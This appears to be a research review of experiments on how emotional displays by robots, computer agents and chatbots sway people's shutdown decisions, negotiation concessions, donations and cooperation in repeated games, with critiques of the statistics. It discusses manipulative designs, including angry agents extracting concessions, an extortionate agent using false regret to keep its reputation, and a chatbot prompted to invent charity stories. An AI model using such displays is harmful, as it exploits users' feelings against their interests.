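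People can also find meaning in a shutdown when the robot makes no plea. In Oberlender and Erel's *It was Tragic* (2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch, then pressed a button to turn it off. When all the motors stopped at once, as they normally would, most students described the movement as if the robot had died. When the arm folded slowly inwards before the motors stopped, most said it had gone to sleep. Some of the unease about switching off a robot may therefore come from the act itself. The experiment measured how students interpreted the shutdown, but not whether they would refuse to carry it out.

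People's attitudes towards robots also matter. In Horstmann and colleagues' experiment, people with strongly negative views of robots took about as long to switch Nao off whether it objected or not. Oberlender and Erel describe a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues in which people with more positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to leave a robot on when it asked them to.

The experimenter in the Nao study left the choice open, and participants lost nothing by sparing the robot. When Bartneck and colleagues restaged one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim, every participant gave it the maximum electric shock under pressure from the experimenter, although many felt uncomfortable. A display of fear can influence people who are free to choose, but it may have little effect when someone insists that they ignore it.

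### Anger and happiness in a negotiation

A display can also help an agent get more for itself. In *The Effect of Expression of Anger and Happiness in Computer Agents*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch (2011) recruited 150 people at a business school to sell a batch of mobile phones to an agent they knew was a computer program. They bargained with it over the price, the warranty and the length of the service contract. Participants could earn up to 760 points for a deal and got none if they reached no deal. More points gave them a better chance of winning $100.

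After the participant's offers in rounds 1, 3 and 5, the agent expressed anger, happiness or no emotion, either on its face or in text. One angry message read "This is a ridiculous offer, it really pisses me off". The agent made the same sequence of offers in every version, and their value to the participant rose from 110 points in the first round to 285 in the last.

Over six rounds, participants lowered their demands by an average of 151 points with the angry agent, 100 with the neutral one and 48 with the happy one. The difference between the angry and happy agents was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the neutral agent. The experiment therefore can't establish whether anger increased concessions, happiness reduced them, or both. Emotions expressed through text and through faces had similar effects.

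The usual explanation comes from *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations* (van Kleef, de Dreu and Manstead, 2004), which found that people used an opponent's emotions to judge the least the opponent would accept. People concede more to an angry opponent, who seems demanding, to avoid ending up with nothing, and they ask for more from a happy one because it seems safe to do so. This reasoning is mistaken when the opponent is a scripted agent, because the angry and happy agents make exactly the same offers.

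The 2011 analysis provides only limited evidence of how much participants lost because of the agent's display. De Melo and colleagues excluded 24 people who had reached a deal before round 6, reasoning that they were probably not taking the task seriously. But some of them might have settled early because of the display. The researchers also measured how far people lowered their demands, not how many points they finally earned.

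Anger had the opposite effect in Weiß and colleagues' experiment, where people gave less to strangers who looked angry. Those strangers had no way to respond, whereas a dissatisfied buyer can walk away and leave both sides with nothing. Anger seems to work mainly as a threat, and a threat requires some power to carry it out. Smiling helped the strangers but not the negotiating agent, a difference that simple emotional contagion would not predict.

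### When anger stops working

Dehghani, Carnevale and Gratch (2014), in *Interpersonal effects of expressed anger and sorrow in morally charged negotiation*, list conditions under which anger tends to win concessions. It works better on people who have poor alternatives or little power, and when it comes across as a threat. A more powerful negotiator may also concede if the anger seems appropriate.

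One set of experiments examined negotiations over things that people refuse to trade. Participants imagined that an earthquake had cut off their town and they had to divide aid packages with another family, including medicine that both families needed for a sick baby. Many said they should not give up the medicine, however great the benefits. Researchers call this holding a sacred value. The other negotiator was a computer agent with a drawn face that looked angry or sad at set points, whatever the participant offered. The second experiment added an agent with a neutral face and asked participants whether each item was sacred to them.

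The table gives the average number of packages conceded, out of three of each kind. The figures for the first experiment cover only medicine, and those for the second are averaged across the items that each person did or did not consider sacred.

| | Angry agent | Neutral agent | Sad agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, medicine sacred | 0.03 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| First experiment, medicine not sacred | 0.48 | Not tested | 0.24 |
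| Second experiment, sacred items | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Second experiment, other items | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

Among the 300 people analysed in the first experiment, those who held the medicine sacred conceded almost nothing to the angry agent and considerably more to the sad one. In the second experiment, people conceded about as much to the angry agent as to the neutral one over sacred items. This makes it doubtful that anger backfired; it appears only to have lost its advantage. However, the second analysis included only 63 people and could easily have missed a modest effect.

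The researchers did not assign people to see the medicine as sacred, so people who did see it that way may have differed from the others in other ways. The researchers did vary how serious the illness was in the first experiment, and people conceded about as much whether the babies had a deadly infection or a minor cold.

Dehghani and colleagues also describe a study by Harinck and van Kleef (2012) in which participants imagined asking an employer for 30 days off and getting only 15. Compared with a neutral reply, an angry one made participants more inclined to take the matter further if they wanted the time to care for their mother, who had broken a leg, but not if they wanted a holiday. The dispute was imagined and between people, but the result suggests that an agent programmed to show anger could provoke resistance when the other person cares about more than money.

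### Emotional appeals from language models

A language model can use emotion throughout a conversation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compares donation appeals by language models and people. It argues that persuading someone to donate mostly means engaging their emotions and motives, for example through empathy or guilt. But an experiment that varied a chatbot's emotional style found little effect of this kind.

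Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, had 360 people chat for three minutes with the language model GPT-4o, playing a fundraiser for a wildlife charity. Its instructions combined three traits, making it optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Optimistic versions focused on success and pessimistic ones on loss and death. Emotional versions used personal stories of grief or joy, while rational ones used statistics. Each participant then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

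Donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions or between the emotional and rational styles. Donations were slightly higher with the pessimistic chatbots, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and explained only about 1% of the variation in donations. The researchers had predicted that optimism would work better.

The chatbots had a clearer effect on feelings. People who talked to a pessimistic version rated their mood 1.85 points lower and also found the chatbot less trustworthy and less competent. Genç and colleagues warn that pessimistic language might create negative feelings that make people comply. Their data fit this poorly, since participants in a better mood tended to give more, about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale. If pessimism did increase donations, it probably did so in some other way.

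The lack of a difference between emotional and rational appeals is also weaker evidence than it appears. In a separate check with 193 people, fewer than half of those who met a pessimistic, rational chatbot recognised it as rational, apparently because gloomy statistics also sounded emotional. The researchers planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed smaller ones. The experiment also doesn't show whether an emotional tone raised donations above what a plain request would have raised, because every participant talked to a chatbot with some emotional tone.

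In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that language models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money to Save the Children. They attribute the advantage to how much information AI can supply quickly. In their experiments on political attitudes, champion debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and the AI wrote 294. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The experiments did not vary emotional expression, so they cannot rule out that it contributed, but they show that large effects on giving need not depend on it.

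### Who gains from the change

These experiments differ in who gains and who loses from the participant's choice. In the anime experiment, the imagined donations would have gone to orphaned children. Participants who spared Nao lost nothing except perhaps a little time. In the ultimatum game and the phone negotiation, any extra points would have gone to the agent that displayed the emotion. The word "altruism" obscures this in the ultimatum game, where the robot's frown was in effect a request for a larger share.

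An emotional display can be harmful even when it makes people more generous. The wildlife charity in Genç and colleagues' experiment was fictional, and the chatbot was prompted to fabricate realistic data and stories. If participants had given their own money, the appeal would have exploited their concern for animals, even though giving to charity is usually good. Someone collecting for a fraudulent cause could also use the method that raised imaginary donations for orphans.

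### Low stakes and first encounters

Much of the evidence on giving comes from experiments with imaginary money. Takagi and Terada cite a study in which people gave about as much in a hypothetical division of money as in a real one. This is some evidence that average donations in the hypothetical experiments are realistic, but a sad face might matter less to people giving away their own money, even if the average gift stays the same. The phone negotiation offered a real incentive, though only a better chance of winning one prize.

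Novelty is a particular problem for the robot experiment because none of the participants had switched off a Nao before and the plea came without warning. Part of their hesitation may have been surprise, which would fade if the robot pleaded every evening. Instead, the effect might grow as people became attached to the robot. Horstmann and colleagues suggest studying people who switch off the same robot after every interaction. Attachment is closer to the situation in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), which tests companion chatbots' replies when users say goodbye.

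Experiments with a single negotiation also can't measure the harm an emotional display does later. De Melo and colleagues point out that if an agent met each person only once, its designer might be tempted to make it show anger every time. They cite research in which people who had faced an angry opponent conceded again in a second negotiation, even though the opponent no longer expressed anger. But those people had to negotiate with the same opponent again, whereas a customer who resented the agent's anger could go elsewhere.

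## Repeated games: do displays keep changing choices?

In a repeated game, players can compare an agent's facial expressions with a growing record of its choices. If players relied only on that record, they would treat two agents that followed the same rule equally, regardless of their expressions. Early experiments tested this with tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the player's previous choice.

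In one study, de Melo and colleagues had 40 people at a business school play 25 rounds against an agent named Ethan, which defected in the first round and then followed tit-for-tat. Players who saw the cooperative display pattern cooperated in 44.6% of rounds, compared with 23.8% for those who saw the competitive one. With so few people, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percentage points.

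The gap was smaller in a related experiment by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, in *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*. Over 20 rounds, players cooperated 69% of the time with the cooperative pattern and 55% with the competitive one. The figures cover 84 of the 126 participants, because the researchers left out anyone who had not seen both the agent's smile and its guilty look. This removed everyone who never cooperated twice in a row, since the agent always defected when a player first cooperated, and mutual cooperation was possible only if the player cooperated again in the next round. Dropping these players raised both averages. It could also have distorted the comparison, since the displays may have influenced who kept defecting. However, de Melo and colleagues report the same pattern with everyone included.

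In these games, the cooperative face was good for the player's score. Players earned 6 points a round for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, and nothing for cooperating with a defector. A player who cooperated in all 20 rounds would have earned 114 points, compared with 60 for one who always defected. The competitive face was misleading because it made an agent that reliably returned cooperation look eager to exploit people.

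Tit-for-tat therefore can't show whether a friendly face helps an agent that takes advantage of people. To test that, de Melo and Terada needed an agent that kept exploiting players who cooperated with it.

### How extortion divides the points

Their 2020 experiment crossed two strategies with the two display patterns, which gave four groups of 74 to 85 people. Each strategy sets the agent's chance of cooperating based on the outcome of the previous round.

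| Outcome of the previous round | Extortion strategy: chance of cooperating next | Generous strategy: chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 0% | 100% |
| Both cooperated | 69.2% | 100% |
| Agent exploited player | 53.8% | 100% |
| Player exploited agent | 0% | 18.2% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36.4% |

The percentages for extortion tie the two players' scores together. To show how, we count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and compare the agent's last action with its chance of cooperating next. After mutual cooperation, for example, the agent goes from 1 to 0.692, a change of −0.308. The last column below gives a second quantity for each outcome, calculated from the points in the investment game.

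| Outcome | Change in the agent's cooperation | 2 + (agent's points ÷ 3) − player's points |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −0.308 | −1.333 |
| Agent exploits player | +0.538 | +2.333 |
| Player exploits agent | −1 | −4.333 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change is 3/13 of the figure in the last column. Over a long game, the changes must average out at zero, because the agent's chance of cooperating can't keep rising past 1 or falling below 0. The last column must then average zero too, which gives

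player's average = 2 + (agent's average ÷ 3).

This holds however the player behaves. If both always defected, each would get 3 points a round. For every point the player gains above that level, the agent gains three, so when the player averages 3.5 points a round, the agent averages 4.5.

In a game of only 20 rounds, the player's expected average can fall below this line by up to 13/60, or about 0.22 points. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues mistakenly give the upper limit of this range as 2 plus one half of the agent's average, although their own general formula gives one third. If the agent averages 5.8 points, the printed upper limit for the player is 4.9, while the correct range is about 3.7 to 3.9.

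The generous strategy produces a similar line with a different constant, so the player's average is 10/3 plus one third of the agent's. Both get 5 if they always cooperate. If the agent averages only 4, the player averages about 4.7, so the agent bears most of the loss when cooperation breaks down.

The players' choices are hard to explain by points alone. Over 20 rounds against the extortionist, a player who always cooperates can expect about 0.8 points a round more than one who always defects. Against the generous agent, the difference is about 0.65. Players therefore had more to gain from cooperating with the extortionist, yet they cooperated with it far less.

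Perhaps they never found out that cooperation would earn them more points. They may also have preferred to lose points rather than reward an agent that took more than its share, and de Melo and Terada cite earlier research in which people punished extortionists. But an extortionist can still score higher than a generous player, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) showed in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* by pairing people with computer players.

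### Conduct outweighs the face

In the 2020 experiment, the agent's strategy changed players' cooperation by about 31 percentage points on average, and its displays changed it by about 10. Over 20 rounds, that is a difference of roughly six cooperative choices for strategy and two for displays. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding variation due to the other factors, was 0.225 for strategy and 0.024 for displays.

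The average combines different results for the two strategies. With generous agents, players cooperated a little under half a standard deviation more when the displays were cooperative (p = 0.003). With extortionists, the displays made no detectable difference (p = 0.447), and De Melo and Terada conclude that expressions had no effect on behaviour in that case.

If that is right, an extortionist gains nothing by displaying regret, and people have a natural defence against this kind of manipulation. But the evidence for a difference between the strategies is weaker than the two p-values suggest. The data for extortionists fit anything from a slight effect in the opposite direction to one almost as large as the effect for generous agents. A direct test of whether the effect of displays depended on strategy was not significant (p = 0.068).

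In a second test, De Melo and Terada checked whether the generous agent with cooperative displays received more cooperation than the other three agents. The result was highly significant, but it probably would have been even if displays had worked equally well for both strategies, because generous agents received much more cooperation whatever their faces showed. The paper also reports 119 degrees of freedom for this test, although 321 people in four groups should give 317.

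Players who faced an extortionist also had less chance to be influenced, because the two display patterns differ only after rounds in which the player has cooperated. Once a player settles into defecting, the extortionist defects too, and its face stays neutral in both versions. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues note that mutual defection was the most frequent outcome with this agent. The displays might have affected people who kept cooperating long enough to see them.

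De Melo and Terada instead favour the explanation that people didn't believe the extortionist. After the game, players rated how genuine the agent's emotions were on a scale from 1 to 7. Generous agents scored 4.9 on average and extortionists 4.0. The difference came from the cooperative displays, since competitive ones seemed about equally genuine with either strategy. Players apparently discounted an extortionist's cooperative displays, as a Bayesian observer who suspected faking would. But with only this one rating, we can't tell when players became suspicious or whether suspicion changed their choices.

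Before each new round, players also estimated how likely the agent was to cooperate. These expectations statistically accounted for 5.5 of the 9.6 percentage points by which displays changed cooperation, and the remaining direct effect was not significant. Both expectations and players' reported joy helped account for the effect of displays on strategy.

De Melo and Terada say this kind of analysis can help establish causality, but it is weaker evidence here because the researchers assigned players to strategies and displays, not to expectations. A player's decision to cooperate may lead them to expect the same from their partner, rather than the other way around.

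### Does the effect fade over 20 rounds?

Cooperation started high, settled at a lower level and fell again in the last round. It dropped much faster with extortionate agents than with generous ones. De Melo and Terada found no significant interaction between round and displays, so they did not detect any change in the displays' effect as the game went on.

This doesn't show that the effect was constant. A gap of 15 percentage points in the first half and 5 in the second would also average 10. The researchers chose their sample size to detect small to medium effects, and detecting a change in a small effect takes many more people.

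Players made their first choice before seeing the agent react to anything, so the displays cannot have influenced it. Any effect must have appeared after that, but the test did not detect this change either, which gives an idea of how insensitive it was.

Even a constant gap could come entirely from displays in the early rounds. A generous agent cooperates for as long as the player does. If a smile after round 1 persuades a hesitant player to keep cooperating, it could start a run of mutual cooperation that lasts for the remaining 19 rounds, even if later displays have no effect. Researchers could test whether later displays still affect choices by swapping the display pattern halfway through the game, but none of these experiments did.

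### Adding a neutral face and a reputation

The 2021 experiment by de Melo and colleagues, with 711 people, used the same two strategies and added agents that kept a neutral face. It also varied the agents' initial reputations. Before the game, participants learned either that their partner's questionnaire answers suggested a cooperative or competitive person, or that nothing was known about the partner.

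Players cooperated more with agents that had cooperative displays than with those that had neutral (p = 0.019) or competitive ones (p = 0.011). The researchers reported no significant difference between neutral and competitive displays. The 2020 experiment left open whether cooperative displays encourage cooperation or competitive ones discourage it. Here, most of the gap between the two seems to come from cooperative displays encouraging cooperation.

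Again, strategy had a far larger effect than displays (partial eta squared of 0.183 versus 0.015). The figure for initial reputation was 0.016, so the agent's expressions over 20 rounds had about as much effect as a brief description before the game. The main analysis lists no interaction between displays and strategy, so the 2020 pattern, in which displays worked only for generous agents, did not clearly reappear in an experiment more than twice as large.

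The last round of this experiment provides better evidence on persistence. De Melo and colleagues reported the human players' final choices against generous agents for comparison in their 2026 work on language models. The figures below combine the three initial reputations.

| Displays of the generous agent | Players who cooperated in round 20 |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | 71 of 111 (64%) |
| Neutral | 46 of 106 (43%) |
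| Competitive | 54 of 112 (48%) |

The cooperative displays still made a difference in the last round, even though players had nothing to gain in points by cooperating then. Players also expected only slightly more cooperation from the agent when it showed cooperative displays, putting its chance of cooperating at about 0.71, compared with 0.67 when it showed competitive ones.

Players may have liked the agent more, or felt that it deserved fair treatment. They may also have kept up a habit of mutual cooperation from early in the game, so even this result doesn't prove that the face still influenced them in round 20. It does suggest that displays can affect choices other than by changing what players expect the agent to do next.

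#### Keeping an undeserved reputation

Participants also rated the agent's reputation before and after the game, on a scale from −50 (likely to compete) to 50 (likely to cooperate). Ratings rose for generous agents and fell for extortionists. Agents with cooperative displays finished with higher ratings than those with competitive displays.

Extortionists that started with a good reputation kept it if their displays were cooperative. Generous agents that started with a bad reputation needed cooperative displays to end with a good one. The first result is the closest these experiments come to showing that a false display can help an exploitative agent. The extortionist's regret suggests that it will treat the player better than it does, and a good reputation could bring it new partners to exploit.

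The evidence for this finding is weaker than for the overall effect of displays. De Melo and colleagues tested each of 18 groups of about 40 people separately to see whether its rating, or the change in its rating, differed from zero. One group's result can be statistically significant while another's narrowly misses, even though the two groups hardly differ. The analysis of all the groups together lists no interaction that would single out well-regarded extortionists with friendly faces. The ratings were also private, and no new player met the extortionist after hearing from an earlier player, so the experiment didn't test whether the surviving reputation would bring the extortionist further cooperation.

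### Robots and unscripted opponents

These results all come from one network of researchers, who used animated faces on a screen. *People's dispositional cooperative tendencies towards robots* (Hsieh and Cross, 2022) used physical robots instead. It was a registered report, in which researchers submit their predictions and analysis plan for review before collecting data.

Sixty people in Glasgow played against Cozmos, small toy robots with animated faces. In each round, both sides chose whether to share coins or keep them. Each participant played 10 rounds with an expressionless robot, then 15 with one that became angry and 15 with one that became sad if it shared but the participant kept the coins. The angry robot hit the table with its lifting arm, while the sad one sighed and lowered its head. Both robots celebrated when they and the participant shared. To make the outcome seem important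 to the robots, the researchers said they would erase the losing robot's memory.

Hsieh and Cross used the Emotions as Social Information account to predict that cooperative people would share more with the sad robot and less with the angry one, and that competitive people would do the opposite. The results did not support this, as the predicted interaction was close to zero. Participants shared in 30% of rounds with the sad robot and 25% with the angry one, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.058, against a threshold of 0.022). People's behaviour towards the expressionless robot predicted their later behaviour much better.

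The null result is uncertain because it comes from only 60 participants. Hsieh and Cross had planned for up to 180, but stopped early because the estimated interaction was smaller than the smallest effect they considered worth finding. Their plan required the estimate to be significantly smaller than that effect.

Some participants also saw little of the robot's emotion. The robot began with a fixed sequence of five choices, three of them to share, and then played tit-for-tat, so someone who always kept the coins would have seen its anger or sadness only three times in 15 rounds. Afterwards, 67% of participants described the angry robot as angry, and just 52% described the sad one as sad.

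The experiment also does not directly contradict de Melo and colleagues' 2020 and 2021 experiments. Their agents all looked angry when the player exploited them, and differed in whether they smiled after cooperation or after exploiting the player. Both of Hsieh and Cross's emotional robots celebrated cooperation. Hsieh and Cross's result counts against the broader idea that the right negative emotion from an agent will bring a defecting player back to cooperation. Participants also shared less with the emotional robots than with the expressionless one (37%), but they always played with the expressionless robot first, so they might have shared less as the session went on.

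A 2017 study by Kayukawa and colleagues, which Hsieh and Cross describe, used displays closer to the cooperative pattern. A Nao robot showed joy after mutual cooperation, shame after betraying the player, anger when the player betrayed it and sadness when both lost. Players found it friendlier and more cheerful than an expressionless Nao but did not cooperate with it more. The study had only 14 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size found in the larger experiments. The Nao also expressed emotions through speech and movement instead of its face, which may have made the displays less effective.

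Smiling can even make an opponent more likely to defect. *Emotional Signaling in a Social Dilemma* lists among the more robust findings about emotional displays that happy opponents invite exploitation, at least in competitive settings, while angry ones avoid it. Earlier studies had scripted one party's expressions, so the researchers studied pairs of people who reacted naturally while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

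This finding resembles the one from the phone negotiation, where people conceded least to the happy agent. It need not conflict with the effect of cooperative displays. In the 2020 and 2021 experiments, agents with the cooperative pattern smiled only after mutual cooperation and looked angry when the player exploited them. A person who smiles whatever happens doesn't warn others against exploiting them. An agent's designer could therefore get opposite results from the same smile, depending on when it appears.

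The effect of displays may also depend on how people make decisions. In *The effect of opponents emotional facial expressions*, a series of experiments from outside de Melo's network, participants cooperated more with happy partners than with angry ones only when they decided intuitively or under time pressure. A long game might weaken the influence of displays by giving players time to think about the agent's record, or strengthen it if players stop thinking once their choices become routine.

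### Language models as players

In 2026, de Melo and colleagues repeated the 2021 design with language models in place of the human players. After each round, the model received an uncaptioned picture of the agent's face. Three older models each played 702 games. Three newer ones, which produce extended reasoning before they answer, each played 180. The table gives the partial eta squared for each factor.

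| Player | Strategy | Initial reputation | Displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Claude 3.5 (older) | 0.957 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (older) | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o (older) | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.030 |
| Claude 4.6 (newer) | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 3 (newer) | 0.863 | 0.238 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.2 (newer) | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.011 |

In an analysis that combined the older models with the human players, cooperation averaged 54.6% with cooperative displays and 43.6% with competitive ones. Displays had no significant effect in the combined analysis of the newer models. In separate analyses of each newer model, only Gemini 3 showed an effect (p = 0.039).

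The table only partly supports the conclusion that reasoning makes a player immune to facial expressions. The clearest decline is between the two Gemini models. Claude's figure was tiny in both generations, and GPT-5.2's is not far below the figure for people. The newer models played about a quarter as many games, which made small effects harder to detect. They also had to explain every decision, whereas the older models did so only in a separate set of games. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two generations differ in training and scale as well as in reasoning.

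The newer models' estimates of the agent's chance of cooperating still varied with its displays, even though their choices mostly did not. In one game against an extortionist, Claude 4.6 wrote that the agent's regretful expression suggested genuine remorse, but that Claude had to defect anyway so that the agent would not expect to go unpunished. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but the example shows how a false display could mislead a player about the agent without changing what the player does.

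Results from the harmony game suggest that part of the older models' sensitivity to faces was a mistake. In this game, green scores 8 points if the partner also picks green and 7 if the partner picks blue, while blue scores 7 or 3. Green is the better choice whatever the partner does, so the partner's attitude is irrelevant. The older models picked green only about 60% of the time, and their choices still varied with the agent's reputation, strategy and displays. The newer models picked green every time at their normal settings. An older model that responded to a smile much as people do may therefore have been responding to the tone of the situation, not to what the smile implied about its likely score.

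The newer models differed most in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma. Against generous agents, Claude 4.6 cooperated in all 90 games and GPT-5.2 in none, regardless of the emotions displayed. Gemini 3 cooperated in 23 of 30 games when the displays were cooperative, 22 of 30 when they were neutral and 10 of 30 when they were competitive. Competitive displays reduced its cooperation, whereas people responded differently to cooperative displays than to the other two. De Melo and colleagues warn that someone who knows which model they are playing against could time their defection.

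## Repeated games: what people say they feel

In the 2020 experiment by de Melo and Terada, an extortionist's displays did not detectably change how often people cooperated with it, but they may have changed how people felt about the game. After each round, the researchers asked players "How do you feel about this outcome?" and let them choose joy, regret, anger, sadness or neutral. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues later analysed these answers round by round. Their data cover 6,380 outcomes from 319 people, two fewer people than in the original report.

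Players reported their feelings after learning the outcome but before seeing the agent's reaction. Any influence of the displays on these reports must therefore have come from faces the players had seen in earlier rounds.

Researchers usually average the feelings players report over a whole game. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues argue that averaging hides what each feeling is about, because emotions are brief reactions to particular events. For example, two players may each report joy in ten rounds, one after cooperating with the agent and the other after taking advantage of it.

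### Which outcomes players enjoyed

To separate these cases, Angelika-Nikita and colleagues calculated a "selfless feelings" score. It is the percentage of mutual cooperation rounds after which players reported joy, minus the same percentage for rounds in which the player exploited the agent. To use invented numbers, if players report joy after 80% of mutual cooperation rounds and 30% of exploitation rounds, the score is 50 percentage points. If they report joy after 60% of each, the score is zero.

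Scores were higher when the agent used the cooperative display pattern. Players got more joy from cooperating with an agent that had smiled after mutual cooperation, and relatively more joy from exploiting one that had smiled after exploiting them. This happened with both extortionists (G² = 242) and generous agents (G² = 233), so the extortionist's friendly displays affected how players felt, even if they did not affect cooperation.

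G² comes from a log-linear analysis, which is a test for tables of counts. The researcher calculates how many reports of joy to expect in each part of the table if displays had no connection with feelings, and then compares these numbers with the actual counts:

G² = 2 × sum of [actual count × ln(actual count ÷ expected count)].

Suppose that, after mutual cooperation, 80 of 100 reports are of joy for one display pattern and 60 of 100 for the other. If displays made no difference, we would expect about 70 for each. G² is then 9.7, whereas chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. With 1,000 reports for each pattern and the same percentages, G² would be 97. A large G² therefore means that a difference is hard to attribute to chance, but the difference itself may still be small, especially when there are thousands of reports.

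Without a neutral face for comparison, the experiment also can't show how much each display pattern contributed to the difference.

### How much joy, and joy about what

Angelika-Nikita and colleagues conclude that a partner's expressions affect how people say they feel far more than its actions do. De Melo and Terada's 2020 analysis of the same experiment seems to show the opposite. They looked at how much joy each player reported over the whole game. Strategy had a large effect (partial eta squared = 0.279), with players reporting more joy against generous agents. The effect of emotional displays was tiny (0.009) and not statistically significant (p = 0.087).

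Both results can be true. Total joy depends on how often each outcome occurs and how often people enjoy it. An agent's strategy strongly influences which outcomes occur, since a generous agent makes mutual cooperation much easier to sustain. Displays change which outcomes people enjoy, but they increase joy after one outcome and reduce it after another, so much of the change cancels out. The table shows how this could work, again with invented numbers.

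| Invented example | Cooperative displays | Competitive displays |
|---|---|---|
| Joy after mutual cooperation | 80% | 60% |
| Joy after exploiting the agent | 30% | 60% |
| Joy after the other two outcomes | 10% | 10% |
| Selfless feelings | 50 points | 0 points |
| Total joy with a generous agent (50% mutual cooperation, 20% exploiting the agent, 30% other) | 49% | 45% |
| Total joy with an extortionist (15%, 10% and 75%) | 22.5% | 22.5% |

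In repeated games, emotional displays change the selfless feelings score by 50 points but total joy by at most 4. Strategy changes total joy by more than 20 points and has no effect on the selfless feelings score.

The claim that expressions matter more than actions therefore needs a qualification. "Actions" here means the agent's strategy over the game, and the score compares feelings after particular outcomes. The agent's and the player's choices together determine each round's outcome, so comparing feelings after the same outcome leaves out the most obvious way the agent's behavior could affect the player's feelings.

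Angelika-Nikita and colleagues also write that an exploitative partner can make a player feel better overall by showing selfless expressions. The 2020 figures give this little support, because total joy was only slightly higher with cooperative displays and the difference could be due to chance. The extortionist's displays more clearly changed how players felt about cooperating with it compared with exploiting it.

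### Did players catch the agent's smile?

To see whether emotional contagion could explain their result, Angelika-Nikita and colleagues checked how often players reported joy in the round after the agent had smiled. The paper gives 51% for generous agents with cooperative displays, 0.02% for generous agents with competitive displays, 0.07% for extortionists with cooperative displays and 0.03% for extortionists with competitive displays.

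These last figures look like proportions printed as percentages. About 85 people played against generous agents with competitive displays, which gives roughly 1,600 pairs of consecutive rounds. A single report of joy would be 0.06% of these pairs, so 0.02% is impossible. The intended figures are probably 2%, 7% and 3%.

Even the corrected figures are hard to interpret. A generous agent always cooperates in the round after it has exploited a player, so when such an agent had competitive displays, the round after its smile had to end in mutual cooperation or in the player exploiting the agent. Players rarely enjoyed the other two outcomes, and they reported joy in 42% of rounds overall, so a rate of only 2% after these smiles would be strange.

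The 2% is more likely the share of all rounds in which the agent smiled and the player then reported joy. It would be low because a generous agent seldom exploits anyone, so it seldom smiles when its displays are competitive. In that case, the comparison mainly reflects how often each agent smiled, and it can't rule out contagion.

Contagion could produce part of the selfless pattern. Rounds of mutual cooperation tend to come in runs, and a player in the middle of a run has just seen the agent smile if its displays are cooperative, or look regretful if they are competitive. Any happiness caught from the smile might last until the player's next report, which usually follows another round of mutual cooperation. A better test would compare players in the same group who reached the same outcome, according to whether they had just seen a smile.

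Angelika-Nikita and colleagues prefer the explanation that people adopt the values their partner expresses. Their slides on the work illustrate this with a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which people dislike earning less than their partner and feel guilty about earning more. In the investment game, a player who exploits the agent gets 7 points, 5 more than the agent, so the outcome is worth 7 − 5β to the player, where β is the weight of guilt. Mutual cooperation gives both players 5 points, so neither feels guilty. Cooperation therefore feels better than exploitation if β is above 0.4. An agent that smiles after exploiting the player suggests that nobody needs to feel guilty in this game, which might push β below 0.4.

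The experiment did not measure guilt in this way, and revenge could explain the same reports. A player who has watched the agent gloat may enjoy getting even rather than the selfish gain. The researchers labeled joy after exploitation "selfish", but players had no way to say why they were pleased.

### Feelings and the next choice

Players' reported feelings predicted their next choice only weakly, and less well than the outcome of the round did. People cooperated most after mutual cooperation and least after mutual defection. Joy made a noticeable difference only after mutual cooperation and after being exploited, and hardly anyone enjoyed being exploited. An extortionist's smile might still give players a reason to keep cooperating if it makes mutual cooperation more enjoyable.

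One reason is that a player can enjoy an outcome without knowing how to get it again. A player who enjoyed exploiting the agent could defect again, but the agent may well defect too. The player could instead cooperate until the agent cooperates again and then exploit it, at the risk of being exploited first. Joy can therefore lead to either choice, depending on what the player expects the agent to do.

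Most players also settled into long runs of mutual cooperation or mutual defection. During these runs, people tend to repeat their last choice regardless of how they feel, so their feelings predict little about what they choose next.

Players reported their feelings, then saw the agent's face, then made their next choice. Among players who had just reported joy at mutual cooperation, those who faced cooperative displays were more likely to cooperate again (G² = 42), while the agent's strategy made no detectable difference (G² = 0.58). Angelika-Nikita and colleagues take this as some evidence that expressions shape the connection between feeling and cooperation. However, after reporting their joy, one group saw a smile and the other a look of regret, and this latest face may have influenced the choice directly.

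Joy has a larger role in the 2020 analysis, but only in explaining the effect of strategy, not of displays. It statistically accounted for about 12 of the 31 percentage points by which strategy changed cooperation. As with expectations, though, joy may be a result of cooperating rather than a cause, because people who cooperate more reach mutual cooperation more often.

### Problems with the reports

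Players knew that their partner would see their answers as expressions on the players' own avatars, so each answer was partly a message. Showing joy after exploiting a partner might seem rude if that partner looks sorry for exploiting you, but acceptable if the partner gloats. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues accept that people may have adjusted their answers in this way, and suggest that players may have been more honest about their pleasure with the gloating agent. If so, the displays changed what people were willing to show, and perhaps not what they felt. The experiment did not include a private version of the question, which would have separated the two.

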